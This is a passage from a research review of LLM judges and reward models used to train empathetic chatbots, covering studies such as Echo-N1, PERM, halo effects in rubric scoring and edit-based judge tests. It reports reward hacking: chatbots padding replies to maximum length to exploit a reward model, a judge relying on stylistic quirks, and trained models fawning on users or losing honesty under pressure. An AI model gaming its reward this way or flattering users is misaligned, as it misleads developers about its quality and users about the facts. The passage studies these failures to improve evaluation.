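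Milder forms of training also amplify a judge's errors. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4 to rate how well characters achieved their goals in role-plays like Zhou and colleagues', then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to imitate the higher-scoring conversations. On 14 hard tasks, GPT-4 gave the trained agent 5.71 out of 10 for achieving its goals, almost the same as the 5.89 it gave an agent played by GPT-4. People gave the two agents 4.29 and 5.25, so the judge overrated the trained agent by 1.42 points and the GPT-4 agent by 0.64.

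One likely reason is that selecting high-scoring conversations also selects ones that the judge overrated. Another is that the small model learned partly from GPT-4's own conversations, and GPT-4 may give higher scores to its own style. People still rated the trained agent above the untrained one on goals, and about two points higher on both believability and relationships. The judge's scores correctly showed that the agent had improved but overstated how close it had come to GPT-4.

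Gandhi and colleagues rewarded their dialogue model only for the qualities that the judge assesses best, but the model still learned to exploit the scores.

### Test accuracy and behaviour in training

A reward model's test accuracy can be a poor guide to its effect in training, as the companion chatbot Echo-N1 shows. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models, one to reward empathy and the other to reward sounding human. The empathy model reads the conversation, infers what kind of support the user wants, reasons in writing and then picks the better of two replies. For its training pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote replies of varying quality, graded them and revised the weaker ones. Each conversation's original annotator checked the grading.

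The familiar test set used conversations and labels from the same annotators as the training data. In the unfamiliar set, a different model, Kimi-K2, wrote the replies.

| Empathy judge | Familiar set | Unfamiliar set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 77.7% | 56.6% |
| Echo-N1's judge, trained from Qwen3-32B | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a long prompt | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| WorldPM, a reward model trained on the same pairs | 98.0% | 78.3% |

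To count as correct, the first three had to pick the right reply in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. WorldPM scores each reply with a single number, so its chance level is 50%.

Training raised the judge's accuracy by 16 points on familiar material and by 12 on unfamiliar material, so most of the improvement carried over. The trained judge scored 93.3% on the familiar set and 69.0% on the unfamiliar one, but much of that 24-point gap could come from a harder test, because the same model scored 21 points lower on the unfamiliar set before any training. Its 69.0% is still far below Gemini's 92%.

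Zhang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are unreliable judges of empathy and human-likeness, even with strong prompting. Their human-likeness results support this, since Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude correctly identified whether a person or a model had written a line only 42% to 51% of the time. For empathy, Gemini's results suggest otherwise. The better argument for training a judge is that prompting Gemini would be expensive. Gemini needed a prompt thousands of tokens long, which psychologists had helped write, and it performed far worse when the researchers shortened the prompt. Reinforcement learning would require sending the full prompt thousands of times.

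The researchers also trained the empathy judge with reinforcement learning. The full reward multiplied a score for picking the right reply by a score for the quality of the judge's written reasoning. When they rewarded only the right choice, the reward soon stopped rising, and accuracy on separate test questions then fell. The judge had begun to rely on quirks of style. With the full reward, accuracy kept improving.

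WorldPM had the highest accuracy on familiar material but failed badly as a reward for training the chatbot. Within a few steps, the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum length whatever their content. WorldPM had learned to reward length itself because the preferred replies in the training pairs were usually longer. Rewarding the chatbot for beating a good reference reply, instead of for a high score, delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000 but didn't prevent it. Replies didn't jump in length when the chatbot was trained with the empathy judge. That training also used the reward for sounding human, which may explain part of the difference.

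The two versions of the human-likeness judge show even more clearly that test accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a judge works in training. One was given a line without its conversation and scored about 91% both on an ordinary test and on difficult examples, which included outputs that earlier judges had misjudged. The other was given the whole conversation and scored 89% on the ordinary test but only 31% on the difficult examples. Yet only the second was usable in training, because the first led the chatbot to sound natural while ignoring logic.

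The finished chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated emotional conversations, while the model it was trained from succeeded in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged these conversations and had also written the reference replies used to train the chatbot. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the chatbot learning to write the kind of reply that Gemini rates highly.

### Rewarding the parts of empathy

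A different way to discourage hacking is to reward several parts of empathy at once, so that warm wording alone earns little. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, do this by prompting GPT-4o-mini instead of training a reward model. The chatbot first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini scores three parts:

- Resonation is how well the analysis captures what the person feels and why.
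- Expression is how well the reply conveys that understanding.
- Reception is how the person would probably feel on reading it.

The scores run from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale them to between 0 and 1 and combine them with a harmonic mean:

Empathy reward = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

If two scores are 1 and the third is 0.25, the ordinary average is 0.75 but the harmonic mean is 0.50, so a chatbot can't easily make up for misunderstanding someone by sounding kind. GPT-4o-mini also assesses replies from a bystander's perspective and lowers the reward for those that are repetitive, unclear or flattering. The reception score is still a model's guess about how a person would feel, and checking it against what recipients actually feel is as difficult as it is for other model judges.

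The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and tested it on EQ-Bench3, a set of difficult social situations. The model's overall score rose from 60.1 to 66.6 out of 100. Training with Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading general reward model, raised it only to 62.3. PERM's score also fell to 62.3 without the reward for resonation. Without the bystander penalty, warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but the overall score fell to 64.9, as the chatbot had started to fawn on users instead of addressing their problems.

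EQ-Bench3's scores also come from a language model. If the model that guided the training and the model that scored the test favor the same phrases, the score can rise without any gain in empathy. The chatbot's score fell to 38.2 when Wang and colleagues trained it on human-written replies. They attribute the drop to the noise and uneven quality of those replies, but the benchmark's judge may also undervalue short, plain ones.

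As a partial check, 68 people compared the PERM chatbot's replies with those of the chatbot trained on the general reward model.

| Scenarios | More empathetic: chose PERM | Handles the situation better: chose PERM |
|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | 50.0% (±10.3) | 61.1% (±10.7) |
| EQ-Bench3 | 66.7% (±9.7) | 72.2% (±9.3) |

People therefore agreed with the model judge on the benchmark's own scenarios, but they saw no difference in empathy on EmpatheticDialogues, the source of the training material. The paper's abstract cites a 70% preference for PERM, but at most two of the study's eight comparisons reached that level.

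PERM relies on a judge that can tell the parts of empathy apart, but Shayegani and colleagues suggest that models recognize empathy only in general. They used 672 conversations in which people had rated an assistant's empathy on several dimensions, such as affective and cognitive empathy. GPT-4 classified the assistant's messages as empathetic or not, and its classifications matched the average of people's ratings better than their ratings on any single dimension.

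This is weak evidence that GPT-4 lacks a finer understanding of empathy. GPT-4 was asked only whether the messages were empathetic, so its answer was unlikely to match one dimension better than the others. An average of the dimensions is also less noisy than the individual dimensions, and therefore easier to match. A fair test would include a separate question about each dimension.

The same study shows that even a general judgement can be far from the user's own. With the best prompt, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.37 with people's ratings, while a trained reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.43. The researchers also trained "expert adapters", small add-ons that give a chatbot a different style of empathy for each kind of task. In conversations about distressing, social and personal situations, one chatbot's average reward score rose from 0.27 to 0.87. But the adapters were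 trained to imitate the same GPT-4o rewrites that the reward models were trained to score highly, so a large gain was almost guaranteed. The researchers acknowledge that people still need to evaluate the adapters.

### When replies differ only slightly

During reinforcement learning, a judge mostly compares replies that one chatbot wrote to the same message, and these are often similar. A test of obvious differences is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge will guide training. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) built the Empathy Preference Benchmark partly to test subtle differences. It has about 1,000 cases, some with everyday questions and others with questions that have a checkable answer.

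For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic and an unempathetic reply with similar practical content. The researchers balanced the lengths of the replies and toned down stock apologies and reassurances, so that a judge couldn't identify the empathetic reply by its length or by phrases like "I'm so sorry". A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, added a short neutral reply for an easier comparison. People rated the replies from 1 to 5, and no one saw two replies from the same case. The reply with the higher median rating in a pair was treated as the more empathetic one.

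| Judge | Agreement on subtle pairs | Agreement on easy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 57.2% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 59.7% | 99.7% |
| Classifier trained on empathy ratings | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| SocioT Warmth, an older automatic score | 50.7% | 11.7% |

The prompted models almost never failed when one reply was curt, but they did little better than chance when both replies were full. SocioT Warmth usually preferred the curt reply. Across the subtle pairs, every judge did better on questions with a checkable answer. GPT-4o's agreement was 71% on these questions and 50% on everyday ones, which are closer to the situations where people want support.

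The low figures probably understate the judges' ability. Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements, which penalizes GPT-4o and Gemini because they score in whole numbers and must often give similar replies the same score. Each human median also comes from only three to five ratings, and the paper doesn't report how well the raters agreed. The published percentages suggest there were about 300 subtle pairs, too few to establish that the trained classifier is better than the prompted models.

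In some pairs, the intended difference in empathy is debatable. For example, one user has packed all the cutlery before a move and has nothing to eat a takeaway with. The empathetic reply acknowledges the frustration and adds, "Don't be too hard on yourself." The reply meant to be unempathetic begins, "These things happen to everyone", which many people would also find comforting. The first reply also opens with "I understand how frustrating it is", so the researchers toned down stock phrases but did not remove them all.

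Even so, a judge that is right 60% of the time on such pairs gives a very noisy training signal. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but if the judge consistently prefers a particular phrase, a chatbot can learn to exploit that preference.

### Whether rewarding empathy lowers accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2025 that training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to agree with users' mistakes. Shi and colleagues point out that any further training can damage a model's existing abilities, whatever the tone of the training data. They therefore trained three models on different versions of the same general conversations, one with the original replies and one with warm rewrites.

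Training on the original replies often harmed performance as much as training on the warm ones. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 27 percentage points with the original replies and by 23 with the warm ones. On trivia questions, it fell by 14 and 5 points respectively. This is good evidence that researchers who don't include such a control can mistake harm from the training material for harm from warmth.

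Warmth may still be part of the cause, because for the other two models, Llama and Qwen, the warm version lost four points more on trivia than the original did. A second experiment used training material that resembled the test tasks and compared uniform warmth with a tone matched to each task, such as direct answers for mathematics and firm ones for mistaken beliefs. Uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs, by 9 to 23 points. With a matched tone, the changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 20. Because this experiment had no neutral version, it is stronger evidence for matching the tone to the task than for blaming warmth. These mixed results don't fully support the paper's statement that warmth "is not the root cause."

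Those experiments used imitation. To test an explicit reward for empathy, Shi and colleagues applied PERM's method to Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling replies, 1 to 5, judged by GPT-4o | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Trivia questions | 35% | 29% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 26% | 20% |
| School mathematics | 87% | 87% |
| Medical questions | 61% | 63% |

Rewarding empathy may thus reduce factual recall and honesty somewhat, but it did not cause a general decline. In a single training run, the model lost about 30 of 500 trivia answers and 8 of 125 honesty items. Some of the trivia answers marked wrong may have been correct, since the test requires an exact match and a chattier answer can fail it. The study also had no comparison run with a reward unrelated to empathy, the control that made the earlier experiment convincing. PERM's bystander judge evaluates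 accuracy, but without a correct answer to check against. Adding verified answers to the reward would be a sensible next test.

### What general benchmarks leave out

Developers often choose a reward model by its rank on a general benchmark. RewardBench, one of the best known, tests whether a reward model picks the better reply in ordinary chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning. RewardBench 2 covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on the subject and questions with several equally good answers. Many of these categories belong to the informational dimension. Neither benchmark has a separate category for empathy or for planning around another person's beliefs.

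A reward model can therefore rank high and still be weak in either. Skywork-Reward-V2 was the top model on RewardBench 2 when Wang and colleagues chose it as their general reward. It slightly improved the chatbot's emotional scores, but people preferred the PERM chatbot's empathy in two thirds of the comparisons on EQ-Bench3 scenarios.

The Empathy Preference Benchmark fills part of the gap, for single replies. It doesn't test whether a reward model penalises comfort that endorses a false belief, a serious omission because training pairs can easily reward such comfort. Planning is covered even less well. To test it, a pair of replies might give Leila the same facts in the same warm tone, but one would correct her belief about the deadline before advising her on the form, while the other would correct it only at the end.

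## Whether separate scores measure separate qualities

PERM's reward stops a chatbot from making up for misunderstanding with warmth, but only if the judge's three scores measure three different things. A rater who likes a reply overall may give it higher scores on every question. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in human ratings in 1920. A judge prone to it might give Sam's kind message a high accuracy score even if he had told Leila the wrong hour.

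In 2024, Hu and colleagues (not the team that wrote about theory of mind) reported a related problem, that LLM judges of the time confused the criteria they had to score. In 2025, Feuer and colleagues described rubrics in which the scores for different factors carry much the same information.

### Why good agreement does not rule out halo

Suppose experts score replies on three qualities, and the scores for any two of them correlate at r. A judge works out only the average of the three and writes that number under every heading. If the experts' scores are equally spread out on each quality, the judge's correlation with them on any one quality is:

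Correlation = √((1 + 2r) / 3)

If the correlation r between the qualities is 0.7, the judge's agreement is 0.89 on all three. It is 0.82 if r is 0.5, and still 0.58 if the qualities are unrelated. A judge that gives the same score for all three qualities could therefore produce higher agreement figures than most of those published for conversations.

Such a judge might be good enough for picking the better of two chatbots overall. But a developer could not use its scores to work out what to fix, and it would misjudge replies that are good on one quality and bad on another, such as a comforting message with a false deadline.

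Scores can also correlate because the qualities themselves do, so correlation alone doesn't prove a halo effect. Someone who reads a message carefully is more likely to notice the writer's distress and to answer the right question. If empathy and accuracy correlate at 0.7 in the replies themselves, an excellent judge's scores for them should also correlate at about 0.7.

At least some judges base their scores on more than a single overall impression. In Shoaeinaeini and colleagues' booking study, the judges preferred the adaptive agents but scored them slightly lower for truthfulness. Judges relying on a single impression would have scored those agents higher for truthfulness too.

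### Essay judges compared with people

To separate halo from real overlap, a researcher has to estimate how good each text is and examine the variation in scores that this doesn't explain. Sunkavalli (2026) did this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, using student essays rather than conversations. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on five competencies. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. If a judge's scores for an essay were all above or all below the predictions, that suggested halo. Sunkavalli subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and measured halo as the average correlation of these differences between competencies.

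Before collecting any data, Sunkavalli registered a prediction that model judges would show more halo than trained people, by more than 0.10. The judges averaged 0.264 and the people 0.148, a difference of 0.116, so the prediction narrowly held. But the people had scored different essays, in English and on different traits. Their average also combined two very different sets of essays, one with almost no halo and one with 0.26.

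Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the people, and the result reversed.

| English essays | Median judge | Range across judges | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. Sunkavalli still treats the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison was added after the first result was known.

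The same human raters' halo figures were between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when the analysis included the judges. The joint analysis estimated each essay's quality from eleven judges and only two people. If a person disagreed with the judges about an essay as a whole, that person's scores would all differ from the estimates in the same direction, and the measure would count that as halo. The reversal is good evidence against the claim that judges are unusually prone to halo, but weaker evidence that they are less prone to it than people.

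The audit also shows that models with similar agreement with human scores can differ widely in halo. On the Portuguese essays, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite correlated almost equally well with the human totals, at 0.51 and 0.50, but their halo figures were 0.15 and 0.49. Someone choosing by correlation would have had no reason to prefer either model, even for giving students separate feedback on each competency.

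Conversations might not give the same results. Warmth might affect a judge's accuracy score more or less than good grammar affects its score for an argument.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a general test in 1959. It measures several traits, each by at least two methods, and compares all the correlations between the resulting scores. In the invented matrix below, the two methods are an LLM judge and a panel of experts, who scored the same 200 conversations on three qualities. The figures in bold are the correlations between the two methods' scores for the same quality.

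| | Judge: emotion | Judge: planning | Judge: information | Experts: emotion | Experts: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: planning | 0.70 | | | | |
| Judge: information | 0.35 | 0.50 | | | |
| Experts: emotion | **0.60** | 0.50 | 0.20 | | |
| Experts: planning | 0.45 | **0.40** | 0.30 | 0.40 | |
| Experts: information | 0.20 | 0.30 | **0.65** | 0.20 | 0.35 |

A quality meets all three criteria if its bold figure is:

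- clearly above zero;
- higher than its correlations with other qualities across the two methods;
- higher than its correlations with other qualities within either method.

Information passes easily, because its correlation of 0.65 is the highest figure in its rows and columns. The correlation for emotion is higher than any between the judge's and experts' scores for different qualities, which reach at most 0.50, but lower than the 0.70 between the judge's own emotion and planning scores. Planning meets only the requirement that its correlation be above zero. The judge's planning scores correlate 0.50 with the experts' emotion scores and 0.40 with their planning scores, so they measure emotion better than planning. Anyone who looked only at the bold figures would conclude that the judge does moderately well on all three dimensions.

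A good judge can fail the comparison within methods if the experts' scores are noisy. Suppose the true correlation between emotion and planning is 0.70 and a judge scores both perfectly, but the experts' scores have a reliability of 0.45. The judge's emotion scores then correlate with the experts' at √0.45, or 0.67, which is below the 0.70 between the judge's own emotion and planning scores. Noise affects the comparison across methods less, because it also lowers the correlation between the judge's emotion scores and the experts' planning scores, to 0.47.

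The test also requires methods that don't share the same errors, so two LLM judges are a poor choice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges and a classifier-like model with human labels. On ratings of whole dialogues, the four automated judges agreed more with one another (average kappa 0.61) than with people (0.35).

A model's description of itself may be no more independent. Contreras found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings of their replies but only 0.18 with people's ratings. This pattern remained after controlling for the length and formatting of the replies. With 25 models, the evidence is only suggestive, and the other four traits did not clearly show the same pattern.

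### Separate traits in simulated users

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied the three criteria to language models role-playing particular people. It measured six personality traits, including assertiveness, respectfulness and creative imagination, by three methods. The simulated person filled in a questionnaire, chose between courses of action in 30 everyday situations, and answered 18 open questions. A fixed key scored the first two, and an LLM judge scored the open answers.

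Zhang and colleagues ran 360 tests on 75 well-known characters and public figures, using different models and ways of describing the person. Scores for the same trait correlated significantly across methods in 99% of tests. This correlation was stronger than those between different traits across methods in 79% of tests and within methods in 71%, and 68% of tests met all three criteria. In two further sets of simulated users, based on chats with anonymous people, 75% and 63% of tests met all three. If the researchers had checked only whether the methods agreed, nearly every trait would have passed.

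Most failures involved a few traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met all three criteria every time. For the well-known people, creative imagination passed the comparison with other traits within methods in only 18% of tests. Intellectual curiosity was also weak in the anonymous sets. Both belong to the same broad trait, open-mindedness, so they may overlap in the simulated people and not just in the scores.

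The 68% pass rate is weak evidence about LLM judges in particular, because only one of the three methods used a judge. The same model also produced the answers for all three methods, so a shared style could have raised the correlations between them. The judge scored each open answer on a single trait, but halo would be most likely when a judge rates the same text on several traits, such as respectfulness and imagination. A test for conversations would need a judge that scores several qualities of the same reply, and a second method that doesn't rely on a language model.

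### Concrete and abstract traits

A judge may distinguish some qualities well and others poorly. Contreras had people and a panel of three LLM judges rate 300 chatbot replies on five traits. Two of these were guardedness, which covers caution and refusal, and deference, which means staying within the user's request and withholding judgement.

| Trait | Judges and people (ICC) | Agreement among people (ICC) | Agreement between judges (correlation) |
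|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Responsiveness | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Boldness | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Deference | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The correlation between judges' and people's ratings was 0.60 for guardedness and 0.14 for deference. A refusal is easy to see, but whether a reply defers to the user depends on what the user expected. Deference resembles the planning dimension in this respect.

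People also found deference hard to rate, but their disagreement may not explain the whole difference. A rough correction for noise in both the human and the judge ratings raises the correlations to about 0.95 for guardedness and 0.41 for deference. The second figure is very uncertain because the human ratings of deference had a reliability of only 0.20.

Concreteness doesn't explain the full order either. Responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to users and engages with them, is the broadest of the five traits and the one people agreed on least. Judges still matched people much better on it than on boldness. Contreras presents the order as a description, not as evidence that abstract traits are harder to judge.

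Even a concrete score can measure something narrower than its name suggests. Across the 25 models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with the number of words in the replies, while people's ratings correlated 0.44, so people evidently did not consider every long reply wordy. A score like the judges' could appear distinct from empathy and accuracy while mostly measuring length.

### Overlap in the experts' own scores

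Human references can have the same problem as judges. Kumar and colleagues checked how far each expert's scores on one question could be predicted from that expert's scores on the others, using the variance inflation factor (VIF):

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in one score that the other scores predict. A VIF of 10 means that the other scores predict 90% of that variation. The VIF was above 10 for all three questions in Empathetic Dialogues and for eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the separate questions in these rubrics may not be very useful.

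For Perceived Empathy, the wording alone could explain much of the overlap. For example, it has separate questions on feeling validated and feeling affirmed, and it is hard to imagine a reply that affirms someone without validating them. Halo is a more likely explanation for Empathetic Dialogues, because its other two questions are about whether a reply is relevant and easy to understand, and a cold reply can still be fluent. The plain correlations would be a useful check, because calculating a VIF without the constant term inflates it whenever all the scores are positive.

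Nine of the study's 21 questions come from Perceived Empathy, and the experts agreed relatively well on five of those nine. If the experts' scores on the nine questions are nearly interchangeable, a judge could match the experts on most of them with one general impression of how supportive a reply is, so Gemini's good results on these questions are closer to one success than to several.

Scores for informational qualities can also overlap with overall impressions. In HelpSteer2, a public set of rated chatbot replies, Rao and Callison-Burch found a correlation of 0.94 between human scores for correctness and helpfulness. A judge could therefore match the correctness scores closely by rating helpfulness, without checking any facts.

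High consistency within each rubric factor does not show that the factors measure different qualities. Zhu describes how Feuer and colleagues compared four judges using Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of items orders the things being rated. They calculated alpha separately for each factor, with the benchmark's questions as the items. Zhu points out that alpha can rise when a judge repeats the same error, so the judge with the highest alpha need not be the most accurate. A judge that copied one overall score into every factor would also get the same alpha for all of them, and that alpha could be high.

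### One criterion per call

One remedy is to score each criterion in a separate call, so that the judge can't base one score on another. Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive judges on the Portuguese essays. It cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 and reduced the halo for five of the six judges.

Part of that drop may come from added noise, so a smaller halo effect doesn't by itself show that the scores are more accurate. When a judge gives five scores in one answer, random leniency affects all of them. In five separate calls, the randomness is independent for each score, which lowers the correlation between them even if the judge is no better at assessing the competencies.

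Rao and Callison-Burch tested accuracy directly. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) gave about 5,000 verdicts on nine sets of material, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. This produced 27 comparisons between the two approaches.

In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the difference in accuracy between separate calls and the whole rubric was reliably within five percentage points. Seven were inconclusive, and four showed a significant difference. Separate calls were better for Luna on answers to general questions, by 5.3 points, and for Gemini on HelpSteer2, by 4.5 points. The whole rubric was better for Luna and Gemini on learners' essays, by 5.9 and 6.1 points. Only the essay results clearly survived correction for multiple comparisons. Four of the nine datasets contained dialogue, and none of the 12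 comparisons on them showed a significant difference.

The gains on essays probably came from the judges becoming less strict, not from telling the criteria apart better. Both had been much too strict before they were given the whole rubric. With it, Luna's average score rose from 1.28 levels below the human raters' to 1.05 below. Its accuracy improved on syntax, vocabulary and phraseology but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

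Luna gave a different verdict 24% of the time when the researchers switched from whole-rubric calls to separate calls, compared with 14% on a smaller sample when they repeated the whole-rubric calls. The changes for better and worse mostly cancelled out, so separate calls may make a judge's scores for different qualities less alike without bringing them closer to people's scores.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how the scores will be used. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric ones, even though they required nearly five times as many requests. A developer who wants one overall ranking has little reason to pay for them. But a developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot has become warmer but less accurate could score a sample both ways, subtract the experts' scores from the judge's, and check whether the judge's errors on warmth and accuracy still rise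 and fall together. This test would be much clearer with replies that differ in only one of those qualities.

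## Editing one quality at a time to test a judge

Researchers can edit a reply so that only one quality changes. If they make the hour wrong in Sam's message to Leila, a judge's accuracy score should fall and its empathy score should stay the same. Because the researchers know what they changed, the test depends less on noisy ratings of whole conversations.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a careful version of this test on one quality, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. The material contains no dialogue, but researchers could adapt the method to conversations.

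### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues describe a judge with two numbers. Invariance, S, is how often the verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the quality alone, such as a change of formatting. Sensitivity, R, is how often the verdict changes after an edit that changes the quality:

S = P(same verdict, given an edit that preserves the quality)

R = P(different verdict, given an edit that changes the quality)

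A high S does not guarantee a high R, or the reverse. A judge that gives every text a 3 has an S of 1 and an R of 0. A judge that changes its verdict whenever any word changes has an S of 0 and an R of 1. One that tosses a coin between two verdicts scores 0.5 on both. All three are useless, and their S and R all average 0.5, so a combined score would not show what is wrong with each. To prove that every other combination is also possible, the paper uses a hypothetical judge that changes its verdict at random, with one probability after neutral edits and another after edits that matter. The two probabilities can be set independently.

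Research on bias in judges mostly measures S, for example by checking whether a longer or better formatted answer gets a higher score. Reporting only the other measure is just as misleading, and *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows this with simulated runs of a support desk. Four kinds of inserted fault left the final reply unchanged, and the judge saw only the customer's request and that reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often, so it can't have detected the faults. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these kinds and none of 100 fault-free runs.

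### Seven judges and overstated claims

Suppose a study finds that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin. A writer can overstate this by extending it to all river basins, which changes the claim's scope, or by dropping the "may", which changes its strength. Chen and colleagues used four kinds of scope edit and three kinds of strength edit, along with neutral edits. One model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that the facts had not changed. Three annotators then read all 478 sentence pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim and 96 of the 190 meant to be neutral.

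The judges, from a third group of model families, graded the sentences. For each judge, the researchers chose a grade cut-off that kept S at 0.90 or above, then measured R.

| Judge | S | R | R for scope edits | R for strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
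| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after about 19 of 20 neutral edits, but also after two thirds of the edits that overstated a claim. This is strong evidence that a judge can give stable verdicts and still have poor sensitivity. It is weaker evidence about the best current judges, because most of these models are small or cheap. The ranking is also rough. GLM-4.7 Flash gave most of its grades too rarely for them to serve as cut-offs, which left the researchers only two usable cut-offs. The model might have shown a higher R if they could have set its S nearer to 0.90.

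The 0.945 does not cover length, the surface feature that researchers most often suspect of swaying judges. Two of the five kinds of neutral edit made sentences longer, and the annotators disagreed too often about whether the longer version claimed more, so the researchers dropped both kinds, as they had said they would.

The gap between scope and strength is 0.121, and all seven judges were more sensitive to scope. The result is less firm than that agreement suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted a gap of 0.33 and said they would consider the idea refuted below 0.10. The confidence interval runs from 0.052 to 0.189, so the true gap could be below that limit. (The abstract also reports that asking a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but the researchers have not yet run that experiment.)

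Response rates varied more between individual types of edit than between the strength and scope groups. Judges responded to 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", and to 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. But they responded to 37.9% of edits that removed a stated condition (a strength edit) and to only 29.9% of those that widened the population (a scope edit). A removed hedge may be hard to notice because the edited text doesn't show where it was. If so, judges could have the same difficulty noticing when a supportive message doesn't acknowledge someone's feelings.

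### Labels that surface features can predict

People usually trust a judge because it agrees with a public set of labels, but Chen and colleagues argue that this agreement can provide almost no evidence that the judge is reliable. They trained simple classifiers to predict which of two replies the labels favoured, using only features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. Random guessing would be right half the time.

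They were right for 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes on chatbots' answers. (The abstract gives this range of 55% to 67% for five label sets, but the fifth contains ratings of individual replies and has no such figure.) RewardBench's designers had tried to keep reward models from scoring well just by preferring long replies. In the released data, always choosing the shorter reply is right 59.7% of the time.

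A judge that matches two thirds of MT-Bench's votes may therefore have done no better than a program with no understanding of the text. These figures don't show that judges rely on surface features. People may also have good reasons for preferring longer answers, and strings of characters reveal some of an answer's vocabulary. Still, Züfle and colleagues' length rule picked the more successful of two conversations 83% of the time, which suggests that ratings of conversations can also be predicted without understanding the text. Comparing two versions of one reply with nearly the same length and wording makes such shortcuts much less useful.

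### Existing tests with several scores or several turns

To test whether a judge confuses qualities, researchers must record the scores that should stay the same as well as the one that should change. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, did this for summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. They made 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 texts, and judges scored every version on 11 criteria. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell for some of them.

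| Edit | Grammar | No contradictions | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Contradict a fact in the source | 2.78 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Delete a sentence | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Contradicting a fact lowered the grammar score almost as much as the score for contradictions, even though the sentence was still grammatical. Deleting a sentence barely changed the informativeness score. GPT-4 responded better to the intended changes, but more of them also affected its unrelated scores. Telling the judges to consider only the named criterion helped slightly and unreliably. These judges are long out of date, but the table is a good model for testing judges of conversation.

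Most tests on dialogue don't show whether a judge can tell one quality from another. *GAUGE* used deliberately impaired agents, which can make a conversation worse in several ways at once. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) used 14 kinds of edit to worsen particular qualities of a conversation. ChatGPT's coherence score fell clearly in 73% of conversations where an utterance had been replaced, but its informativeness score fell clearly in only 4% of conversations where content had been removed. The study reports only the score that each edit should lower, so a judge that lowered every score after every edit would have had a perfect result.

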